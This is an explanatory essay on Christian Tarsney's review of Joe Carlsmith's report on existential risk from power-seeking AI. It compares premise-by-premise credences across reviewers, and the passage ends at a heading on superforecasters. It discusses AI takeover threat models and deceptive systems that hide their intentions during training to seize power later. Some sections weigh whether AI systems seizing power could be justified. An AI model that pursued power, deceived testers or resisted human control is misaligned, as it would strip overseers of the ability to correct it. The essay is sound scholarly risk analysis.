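# Christian Tarsney's review of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

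## Carlsmith's argument and how it was reviewed

In 2021 the philosopher Christian Tarsney reviewed Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report on whether advanced AI systems might take power from humanity and keep it. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder where Carlsmith then worked, asked outside readers to assess the report and to put a probability on each of the six premises in its argument. Tarsney's probabilities multiply to a 3.5% chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith's own estimate at the time was about 5%.

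Both men are philosophers by training. Tarsney's curriculum vitae (2022) lists a research fellowship at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute from 2018 to 2022, including a period as acting assistant director that covered all of 2021, and gives ethics and decision theory as specialties. A later version (Tarsney, 2025) adds the philosophy of AI and an assistant professorship at the University of Toronto. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and now works at Anthropic on the constitution for its Claude models, according to Forethought's profile page *Joe Carlsmith*. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

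Carlsmith belonged to a team that investigated and wrote up the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, especially its beliefs about AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that one of the team's aims was for a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the staff to be able to follow their reasoning, and either be persuaded by it or tell them where it went wrong. Publishing critical reviews fits that aim. The 5% estimate was Carlsmith's alone, since Open Philanthropy says it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree.

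### The systems in question

Carlsmith's argument is about APS (Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware) systems. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent what gaining power over people and its surroundings would bring it. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its planning.

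AlphaGo plans its moves in Go but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A text generator in the style of GPT-3 that writes a business plan on request fails the earlier planning test, because it doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions. The standard is lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", since a system could meet it by excelling at hacking and little else, and a large collection of smaller programs can count as one system. Carlsmith set the standard low on purpose, so some systems that meet it would pose little threat, which matters for the later premises.

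Carlsmith focuses on power because it helps with a very wide range of objectives, so a capable planner has a reason to want it almost whatever else it wants. This thesis, called instrumental convergence, is disputed. A strategically aware planner with the wrong objectives might work against the people trying to correct it, unlike a reactor leak, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. Carlsmith grants that AI systems with no interest in power could do a lot of harm, but he expects humans to contain it, since such systems would not resist correction.

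### The six premises

Carlsmith gives each premise a credence (a subjective probability), assuming that all the premises above it in the table are true. The last column shows the running product of these credences.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
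| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
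| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The report contains little argument for the timelines figure. Carlsmith relies on research by colleagues, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that extrapolates from trends in machine learning and gives a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. He also cites a survey of experts but rightly warns against giving its numbers much weight. Depending on how the question was asked, the median expert gave a chance of more than 30% or more than 50% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2066, but a chance of only 3% or 10% that labour would be fully automated by the same year.

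Carlsmith's main reason for expecting incentives to build APS systems is that planning and strategic awareness are useful for much of the work people want AI to do. These capabilities may also emerge without anyone intending them as systems grow more sophisticated. He uses "incentive" in a slightly unusual sense. If people want tables and the only tables that can be made are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. The remaining 20% probability is mostly for a future in which collections of specialised tools do the work and there is little need for APS systems.

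Alignment difficulty is the most intricate premise, and the one Carlsmith says he finds hard to think about. It concerns only the situations a system would meet once deployed. A system that would grab power only in circumstances that never arise counts as safe, so limits on capabilities, monitoring and well-chosen incentives can all help, alongside better objectives. Carlsmith expects fully aligned systems to be very difficult to build, but thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. The premise also compares the difficulty of building safe systems with that of building unsafe ones that look good enough for somebody to deploy. An unsafe system might look good enough by hiding its intentions, but Carlsmith treats this as a fairly specific behaviour that requires the system to care about being deployed and its developers to miss the deception.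 Overconfident developers and competitive pressure could also lead to an unsafe system being deployed without any deception.

Carlsmith's credence rises back to 65% for high-impact failures because, if the first three premises hold, people are probably building dangerous systems and are tempted to use them. The threshold for high impact is $1 trillion in 2021 dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. His main reason for doubt is that he expects a good number of warning shots first, which are early, limited failures that alert people while they can still correct the problem. Those responsible would also have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He weighs these points against the number of actors involved, their uneven caution, and his pessimism about international coordination.

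Carlsmith puts the chance of disempowerment at 40%, given that power-seeking AI has already caused damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. The estimate isn't higher because the end of human control would be a far greater failure than that. It isn't lower because a world that has reached this point has already failed to respond adequately to smaller warnings.

For the last premise, Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a future in which people survive but have lost any real say over what civilisation becomes. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought about this premise very much. One reason to doubt it, he notes, is that the AI systems in charge might make something good of the future. He also allows that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to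 be right, but he objects to humanity being forced into it by systems it no longer controls.

### From six credences to one figure

The multiplication rests on a standard rule of probability. The chance that several claims are all true equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5)

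With Carlsmith's numbers this is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.051.

When filling in a form, it is easy to forget that each credence is conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith's credence in high-impact failures is 65% if the first three premises hold, but his numbers imply only a 13.5% chance that all four hold by 2070. Someone who entered the smaller number on the fourth line would be counting their doubts about timelines, incentives and alignment twice. In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises and drops the one about incentives. His credence in alignment difficulty then falls from 40% to 35%, because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer risky systems would look worth deploying. He included this version partly to check the worry that long chains of premises push the total down, and its total is still about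 5%.

The 5% estimate covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI by 2070. It excludes people using AI to seize power for themselves and AI failures that involve no power-seeking. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then; a later date would raise the estimate. Even within this scope, he regards 5% as a lower bound, since someone might build a dangerous APS system without a strong incentive to do so, for example out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

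He also reports that the estimate is unstable. The total ranges from roughly 1% to 40% when he uses low-end or high-end values for the premises, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. The gap between Tarsney's 3.5% and Carlsmith's 5% is small by comparison, so neither the closeness of the two totals nor the difference between them means much. Their disagreements about the individual steps of the argument are more informative.

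Carlsmith put the risk at 5% when Tarsney responded to his argument, but he later raised his estimate. In a note added to the report in May 2022, he put it above 10%, while leaving the six original credences unchanged. In November 2025, on leaving for Anthropic, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys the entire future of the human species. That claim is broader than the one in the report, with no 2070 deadline and no restriction to the six premises, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

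### How the review worked

Each reviewer filled in the same form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. It began with general questions about whether the project made sense, what the key argument was, and whether the report was clear, reasonable and convincing. Reviewers were then asked to go through the premises one by one, giving any objections to the reasoning and a probability for each premise. Open Philanthropy planned to pass the answers to Carlsmith to help him improve the next version, but reviewers could send anything private by email.

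Reviewers were asked to assign "rough subjective probabilities to imprecisely operationalized claims", on the view that even a rough figure is better than a word like "plausible". The copy filled in by Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*, includes a footnote that defines such probabilities through bets. Someone thinks an event is less than 10% likely if they would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than if the event happens. This definition works slightly less well for an existential catastrophe, because $10,000 may not be worth much to anyone afterward.

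Carlsmith then wrote replies into the documents, in blue, and some of these exchanges show that the claims were loose enough for two people to fill in the same line of the form and estimate different things. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote in his copy that he had trouble giving a probability to the permanent disempowerment of humanity because he wasn't sure which outcomes counted, such as whether a world run by emulated human minds would qualify. Carlsmith replied that in his typical scenarios humans were killed off, imprisoned or simply deprived of resources, and that some versions of Garfinkel's case were borderline. The two also meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel thought of it as a system improving its behaviour through simulated experience, while Carlsmith thought of it as a system choosing an action by predicting what the action would lead to. A certain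 simple kind of neural network could never plan after training under Garfinkel's definition, but it could under Carlsmith's.

The reviewers' estimates are best taken as considered individual judgements. They aren't based on measurements, there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a base rate, and most of the estimates can't be scored for decades. They have some weight because the reviewers had read a detailed argument and gave reasons that others can check. But they are not independent estimates of the same quantity. Everyone worked from Carlsmith's report, and most kept to his six steps, though Nate Soares gave only three probabilities. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and at least two of them, Garfinkel and Soares, had commented on the report earlier. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about himself, which is that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily" selected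 for being concerned about it.

The report became public in April 2021, and Aschenbrenner dated his review 10 August of that year. On 16 December, Carlsmith (2021) published *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which contains the reviews he had permission to share, including Tarsney's, and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Carlsmith added reviews by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023. In October 2023, he added forecasts from 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, whom the forecasting company Good Judgment had recruited with funding from Open Philanthropy. Their form was almost the same as Tarsney's, but also asked whether multiplying through so many premises had distorted their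 answer.

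## Tarsney's estimate, premise by premise

Tarsney and Carlsmith give the same credence to one premise, the incentives to build APS systems. Tarsney gives lower credences than Carlsmith to the premises about timelines, high-impact failures and catastrophe, and higher credences to those about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. The ratio in the table below is Tarsney's credence divided by Carlsmith's, so a ratio below 1 lowers Tarsney's total relative to Carlsmith's and a ratio above 1 raises it.

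| Premise | Tarsney | Carlsmith | Ratio | Tarsney's running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 55% | 65% | 0.85 | 55% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 44% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 22% |
| High-impact failures | 40% | 65% | 0.62 | 8.8% |
| Disempowerment | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 4.4% |
| Catastrophe | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 3.5% |

The six ratios multiply to about 0.69, so Tarsney's total is a little over two-thirds of Carlsmith's. Small changes in the estimates would close that gap. The form called for only rough figures, and Tarsney gave round numbers. His total would have been 2.0% if his estimate for every premise had been five percentage points lower, and 5.9% if every one had been five points higher.

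### Where the difference comes from

Tarsney and Carlsmith disagree most about high-impact failures. Replacing Tarsney's figure for that premise with Carlsmith's 65% raises Tarsney's total to about 5.7%, above Carlsmith's own 5.1%. No other single replacement puts Tarsney's total above Carlsmith's. Using Carlsmith's figure for either timelines or catastrophe gives about 4.2%, and using both gives 4.9%.

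Once people have the means and the motive to build APS systems, Tarsney thinks a takeover is about as likely as Carlsmith does. Out of 100 cases in which the first two premises hold, Tarsney's estimates imply that alignment is difficult in 50, AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage in 20, humanity permanently loses power in 10, and 8 end in existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's corresponding numbers are 40, 26, a little over 10, and just under 10. Tarsney's higher estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment almost exactly cancel his lower estimate for high-impact failures. The remaining difference, 8.0% against 9.9%, comes mostly from the catastrophe premise, and the disagreement about timelines widens the gap between their overall estimates.

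In 10 of Tarsney's 100 cases, AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage but humanity keeps some of its power, compared with between 15 and 16 of Carlsmith's. Tarsney expects fewer disasters of this size than Carlsmith does, but thinks each is more likely to end in a complete loss of control. These beliefs are compatible, because if people catch most failures early, the ones that still reach a trillion dollars will tend to involve systems unusually good at evading correction or a society unusually bad at correcting them. This explanation is an interpretation of the two numbers, and Tarsney may have had other reasons for them.

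The split between high-impact failures and disempowerment may also not deserve much weight. Garfinkel wrote in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he found the two hard to judge separately and would rather estimate disempowerment directly. Combining the two gives 20% for Tarsney and 26% for Carlsmith, a gap of six points, compared with 25 points on one line of the form.

Carlsmith's summary table of the reviews lists two main objections from Tarsney. He was somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures, and he thought it plausible that, in scenarios where AI systems disempower humans, humans should have given them power and didn't. The table doesn't explain why his figure for timelines is ten points lower than Carlsmith's, or why his figure for alignment difficulty is higher. Tarsney later examined the idea underlying alignment difficulty, that capable agents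 would want power, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

### Optimism about high-impact failures

The threshold for this premise applies to all deployed APS systems combined, so many moderate failures could reach it without any single disaster. For comparison, Carlsmith puts the cost of the Chernobyl accident at about $770 billion in 2021 dollars and cites an estimate of about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States.

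It is less clear what the damage would consist of. Garfinkel mentioned a financial crash, a pandemic from a laboratory leak and a policy that slows economic growth, and said that some of these would be much more worrying signs of a coming takeover than others. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous. He added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for example by running their own successful economy and expanding into space much faster than humans did. Someone who had this sort of takeover in mind could give the premise a low probability and still be just as worried about losing control.

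Tarsney thinks it more likely than Carlsmith does that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to use. Yet even if this is so, he puts the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at only 40%. These estimates are consistent because the alignment premise is about engineering, while the damage also depends on what people do with the systems they can build. Carlsmith makes this point too. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, not keep dying in crashes. If developers couldn't stop cleaning robots from killing cats, they would have trouble selling the robots. Failures are also expensive for the companies responsible. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion directly, and it lost tens of billions more when customers cancelled their orders.

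He replies that the systems to worry about are the ones that don't obviously fail. A system can behave well in every test and then meet situations that the testers never foresaw, especially if the world is changing quickly and nobody understands how the system works. It may also gain new abilities after its release. If it is hiding its intentions, good test results are weaker evidence than they seem.

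To show why people might use such systems even when they know the danger, Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans. The chimps don't care about helping people, but will work for food and entertainment. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic breaks out, and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine. They could also help someone win a Senate race, make a billion dollars or gain a military advantage. Some people would give the chimps more influence in exchange for this help, and their competitors would start losing if they refused to do the same. Even if every chimp cooperated at first, some would eventually find opportunities to get more food and entertainment by taking power.

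Competition makes this worse in several ways. One deployment may add so little risk that it is a reasonable gamble for the company making it, but many such gambles together are a serious danger to everyone else. As more groups learn to build APS systems, the chance grows that one of them will be reckless or mistaken. Groups that spend less on safety may also advance faster, which pressures careful groups to do the same. Carlsmith doesn't treat any of this as inevitable. Pharmaceutical companies also compete hard, and he suggests that regulation, legal liability and market forces may keep their safety standards up.

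An optimist could accept most of this and still expect people to learn from early failures. Carlsmith expects many such warning shots, but gives three reasons why they may not be enough:

- People may notice a problem without being able to solve it, or may fix only the symptom. Penalising a system for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that its trainers can detect.
- More capable systems are better at judging which attempts to gain power would fail, so warnings could become rarer while the underlying problem remains.
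- Some developers may carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or the rewards worth it.

He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the problem in the 1980s, but it was still growing when he wrote. He also gives evidence on the other side. High-profile accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely held back from human cloning.

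Tarsney's 60% chance of avoiding a trillion dollars of damage doesn't have to depend on alignment being easy. People might decline to use systems they can't trust, or correct early failures well enough to limit the damage. The systems might be too limited in their abilities or in how far ahead they plan, which is one of Carlsmith's own reasons for doubt. The damage might also come after 2070, which is more likely if APS systems arrive late. This possibility lowers the estimated probability of damage by 2070 but doesn't make the future safer.

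General restraint looks the weakest of these possibilities. It has to hold for every group able to build a dangerous system, and the chimpanzee example gives good reasons to think it wouldn't. Early correction requires less, because people could make some serious mistakes and still stay below the threshold. It works best while systems are still bad at hiding their failures. Carlsmith thinks that period could be short, or might not happen at all, since the understanding a system needs to see that power is useful is similar to the understanding it needs to predict when it would get caught.

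### Whether humans should have shared power

Tarsney's other objection is moral. The summary table doesn't tie it to a premise, but it seems to fit best with the one about catastrophe. Tarsney gives a 20% chance that permanent disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gives 5%. Using Carlsmith's figure for this premise would raise Tarsney's total from 3.5% to 4.2%.

Suppose people create AI systems with experiences and interests of their own, keep them under strict control and give them no say in how the world is run. The systems eventually seize power. Humans have lost control permanently and against their will, so the disempowerment premise is true. But the systems may have had a just claim to some of that power, and they may go on to build a society that is good for themselves and tolerable for humans. That future might be as good as the one humans would have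 made, or better. In that case, the takeover would not have come close to destroying all of humanity's potential.

The refusal to share power might even make takeovers more likely, because systems that humans had treated fairly could have less reason to rebel. An unusually large share of takeovers would then follow bad treatment, so the cases that matter for the catastrophe premise would not be typical of relations between humans and AI systems.

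Garfinkel made a related argument at greater length. Humans might enslave AI systems, keep their numbers far below what would be morally ideal, or create systems whose experiences are bad. Humans may also be so unwilling to give up power that they would only lose it by accident. If all this is true, an accidental loss of power could be better than no loss.

However, this objection lowers the probability of catastrophe only if the AI systems that deserved power would also tend to use it well. Whether humans ought to have shared power depends on how they treated those systems, while the catastrophe premise is about how good the future would be. A system that humans had badly wronged could still do terrible things once in charge, and the future could turn out well under a system to which they owed nothing.

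The definition of catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential affects the probability of this premise too. Carlsmith notes that Ord would extend "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that humans create, so a flourishing society of AI systems could fulfil part of humanity's potential. It is also unclear how to measure potential. If it means the best future still possible, a world under AI control might keep nearly all of it, because the systems could in principle choose to create something wonderful, however unlikely that was. If it means the expected value of the future, the same takeover could be a catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves this question open, so two reviewers could picture the same future and give the premise different probabilities.

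Carlsmith accepts much of the moral case. Near the start of his report he says he isn't assuming humans should always keep power, and later he allows that AI systems may have just claims to political rights and autonomy. The form Tarsney filled in included the same point, that the right way forward might involve humans deliberately ceding power. Carlsmith objects only to a transfer of power that humans haven't knowingly chosen.

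He doesn't think a compromise made under threat would be much of a substitute. Humans might end up sharing power with systems they could no longer defeat, for example because the systems had made too many copies of themselves to destroy. He thinks the situation would probably be dire by then, because systems with long-term goals that had already taken some power would have good reason to take more, and sharing the world with humans would give them more chances to do so.

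This explains why Carlsmith wants to prevent a forced transfer of power, but it doesn't justify his 95%, because a future nobody chose could still be good. He also needs to show that systems willing to seize power would probably use it badly. His main argument is that intelligence doesn't lead an agent towards the right goals. Making a program smarter when it's designed to lose at chess won't make it try to win, or to reduce poverty. He adds that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities, and that systems much more powerful than people would have little strategic reason to be kind to them. He sees some grounds for hope, such as the chance that the systems would be conscious and happy, or would share some human values.

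In a reply to Aschenbrenner in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Carlsmith describes a takeover that Tarsney's objection wouldn't cover. Many powerful AI systems, none of them conscious, compete to maximise clicks on different websites, and humans can no longer compete with any of them. It is hard to see what humans could have owed these systems, and a future devoted to clicks would be worth very little. So how far the objection should lower the probability of the catastrophe premise depends on how likely the systems taking over are to have interests that matter morally and to want something worth having.

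## How the estimate compares with the other reviews

Twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report are public, and their overall estimates range from more than 77% to about one in five million. Tarsney's 3.5% is the sixth highest, just above the median of about 2.75%. It looks low only compared with the estimates of Carlsmith and the most worried reviewers.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
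|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
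| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

With so few reviewers, the ranking depends heavily on who took part. Lifland and Levinstein sent their reviews after 2021. Without their estimates, the median is 2% and Tarsney's estimate ranks fourth of ten. The mean of all twelve is about 17%, most of which comes from the estimates by Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland.

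The 2070 deadline also affects the comparison with David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, who gives only a 10% chance that APS systems will be possible by then. If they are, his other figures imply a 17% chance that humanity permanently loses power to them, compared with 8% for Tarsney. Wallace's overall estimate is lower than Tarsney's only because he expects the technology later. He also suspects that people won't learn how to build APS systems without learning a good deal about how to shape their goals.

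Tarsney is near the middle of the group on most premises, but not on high-impact failures. The median credence there is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's, and only two reviewers went below Tarsney's 40%. One was Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, who gave 10% because early warnings should lead people to fix problems in time. Anonymous 1 also thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, since far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems, but gave a 90% chance of disempowerment if a trillion dollars of damage does happen. Tarsney's figures show a milder version of this pattern.

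### Doubts about alignment difficulty

Tarsney's total would fall to about 1.1% if he shared Garfinkel's 15% credence in alignment difficulty. Garfinkel explains that credence at length in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He accepts instrumental convergence as the claim that, for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan involves gaining power in harmful ways. But Carlsmith needs a claim about the systems people would actually build, namely that if a system has flawed objectives and misbehaves in some situations, it will usually seek power in some situations too.

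Garfinkel offers a counterexample in which a robot learns the wrong objective without learning to seek power. Trainers penalise the robot for anything close to violence, and also for walking through the one fire exit in the training building. In a new building, it remains peaceful but sometimes uses the fire exits. Carlsmith found the example useful. He replied that the case for power-seeking seems stronger for systems that pursue outcomes than for systems that follow behavioural rules, and that his report needed to be clearer about this.

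A second example shows that how useful power is to a system differs from how hard it is to train the system not to seek it. A toy car can do almost nothing with its engine off and a huge number of things with it on, so nearly any objective gives it a reason to start the engine. But if people give it negative feedback whenever it starts the engine, it will soon learn to keep the engine off. A faster car would gain even more options from starting its engine, but would be just as easy to train.

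Real systems are more complicated, but Garfinkel doubts that ordinary training errors would turn a helpful assistant into one that competently seizes power. He expects that it would make clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation along the way, and that people would penalise them. He contrasts planes, which crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, with trousers, which wouldn't explode under any sensible way of making them. He thinks it is still an open question where the risk of AI killing everyone falls between these two cases.

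Carlsmith worries mainly about a different case, in which a system might behave well during training because it wants power later, and rewarding its good behaviour would then reinforce the scheming behind it. He says he would feel a lot better if he knew such scheming would never happen. Garfinkel agrees that planning makes the danger more plausible, because a system could work through bad strategies internally where nobody sees them. Garfinkel's examples show that the usefulness of power isn't enough to establish the alignment premise. But in both, the trainers can see the behaviour they want to prevent, so the examples are weaker evidence about a system that hides its motives.

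David Thorstad, another philosopher, is far more confident than Garfinkel. He wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. His estimate is so low almost entirely because of two credences, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. If both were 50%, as Tarsney's are, Thorstad's total would be about 1.1%. Very low probabilities can be reasonable, but these two leave almost no room for the possibility that he misunderstood the question, and he asked for clearer definitions of planning and strategic awareness. Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, may have misread the catastrophe premise, according to a note in Carlsmith's summary table.

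The four philosophers among the reviewers gave very different estimates. Levinstein's, 12%, is about 600,000 times Thorstad's, with Tarsney's and Wallace's in between. Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, to advantages humans might have besides intelligence, and to the chance that humans would hand over power voluntarily. He also pointed out that humans aren't especially power-seeking.

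### Disagreement about whether society would respond

Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failures but gives only a 20% chance that such failures would lead to disempowerment. Tarsney expects people to prevent more of the disasters, while Aschenbrenner expects people to recover from more of them. If alignment is difficult, the chance that humanity loses power is 13% on Aschenbrenner's figures and 20% on Tarsney's.

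Aschenbrenner argues in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims, such as China and Amazon, and that competition keeps them in check. A dangerous AI system would likewise face rival systems, specialised cyber-defences and armed forces able to destroy its data centres. He thinks a takeover would require either a sudden leap in one system's abilities or many systems deceiving people in similar ways for years.

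Carlsmith replies that competition among AI systems doesn't necessarily protect humans. No single human rules the world, and human groups hold each other in check, but chimpanzees still have no power compared with humans. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if people and the tools they control can keep up with the misaligned systems, and Carlsmith suspects that defences built from weaker tools would be a temporary fix at best. He adds that many systems might fail together because nobody may have worked out how to align any of them. His reply seems a good answer to the analogy with China and Amazon, since both are run by humans and depend on them. But it doesn't show that defenders would lose, and Carlsmith takes some comfort from the bargaining he expects between humans and AI systems if progress is slow.

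Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has much less faith in society's response. He thinks things will end badly if alignment takes longer than the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody releasing a dangerous one, even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard. He expects confusion and self-deception in that period, and he doubts there would be many useful warnings. A warning would have to come from a system that could do enormous damage but couldn't take over, and Soares thinks AI might pass through that range quickly. Carlsmith expects years of experience with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to be informative, and delays before anyone uses them widely.

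Soares and Aschenbrenner draw different lessons from the pandemic. Soares sees the response to Covid-19 as evidence that governments handle large threats badly. Aschenbrenner thinks it shows they are too cautious about new technology, because regulators paused a vaccine over very rare side effects and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines sooner. Both can be right about Covid-19, since a government might be too slow both to approve a vaccine and to stop a dangerous experiment. The pandemic is therefore weak support for either forecast about AI.

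Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches the future of AI, agrees with Soares about much of this and expected APS systems sooner than most, with a median date of 2030. He gives a 95% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to permanent disempowerment, while Tarsney gives 50%. He argues that much of the optimism in the debate depends on getting suitable warning shots, and that there are many ways not to get them. Lifland is also more pessimistic than Tarsney at almost every step, partly because many different groups might build APS systems. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought that Carlsmith's account of deployment relied too much on people weighing costs and benefits rationally, and that Carlsmith said too little about their biases.

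### Whether AI systems might have better values

Aschenbrenner's 50% for catastrophe comes closest to Tarsney's suggestion that humans might have owed AI systems some power. He gives two arguments for it. The first is that people would fight hard against a system with terrible aims, so one that succeeded in taking power would probably be only slightly misaligned. It might maximise economic output and neglect opera, for instance, which Aschenbrenner doesn't think would be much worse than what society does now. The second is that AI systems might have better values than humans. Evolution is a crude process, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he sees no clear reason why training couldn't do the same.

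Tarsney's doubt is about whether humans should have given AI systems power, and it doesn't require those systems to be wiser than people. Aschenbrenner's second argument does require something like that and is harder to defend. Carlsmith responds to it by repeating that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and adding that values depend on an agent's particular history. In response to the first argument, he says he thinks most takeovers would happen because people couldn't stop them, not because they didn't mind.

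Aschenbrenner may also have counted some of his optimism twice. He wrote that his 20% for disempowerment mostly covered outcomes that would be catastrophic. If so, his credence that disempowerment would be a catastrophe should be close to 100%, not 50%, and his total would be about 1% instead of 0.5%.

### Whether multiplying the steps lowers the answer

Soares and Lifland argue that Carlsmith's method itself leads people to answers that are too low. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and it can happen in three ways:

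- People may count the same doubt at more than one step.
- They may avoid very high probabilities because these feel overconfident. Six steps at 95% each give a total of 74%, but six at 80% give only 26%.
- The conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false, and the product leaves those cases out.

Soares adds that survival could be broken into steps just as easily. Suppose 20 groups can build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 98% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that all 20 avoid it is 67%. Lifland makes a similar point with board games, where players often think about how to reach a winning position and not just how to avoid losing. He would ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state is important, but he thought a broader focus on good futures would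 bring in too many other questions, such as whether humans would misuse aligned AI.

Some reviewers' own numbers support the objection. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall and cited the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason for the difference. Garfinkel later said that his total of 0.4% surprised him and that he would have guessed a couple of percent. Soares used only three steps and still thought 77% was probably too low. These reports come from only three people, two of whom already believed in the bias, so they don't establish how large it usually is.

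Carlsmith takes the problem seriously. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a critic who thought his estimate was far too low guessed that this fallacy explained much of their disagreement. Carlsmith replied that refusing to split up a claim can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold. He also pointed to his appendix, which has the three-premise version and another that reverses the argument to conclude that there will be no catastrophe. The three-premise total is somewhat reassuring about his own figure, but he already knew the longer version's answer when he chose the new numbers.

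It isn't clear that Tarsney's 3.5% is too low for the same reason. His total is the product of his credences, and there is no separate gut estimate to compare it with. Avoiding extreme numbers can also push a total up, since someone who thinks a premise is 10% likely might write 40%. Tarsney's credences are all between 40% and 80%, so this bias could have raised or lowered his total. There is also little sign that he forgot to assume the earlier premises, since his credence in disempowerment is higher than Carlsmith's. His total should still be somewhat higher to account for the omitted cases. If he had also set every credence ten percentage points too low, the corrected total would be 9.5%.

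Even then he would be a long way from Soares, and grouping the steps differently wouldn't close the remaining gap, because the two disagree about AI. Tarsney's last three credences multiply to 16%, while Soares gives 95% for roughly the same part of the argument. Tarsney expects people to contain most dangerous systems, whereas Soares expects them to fail almost every time.

### The superforecasters

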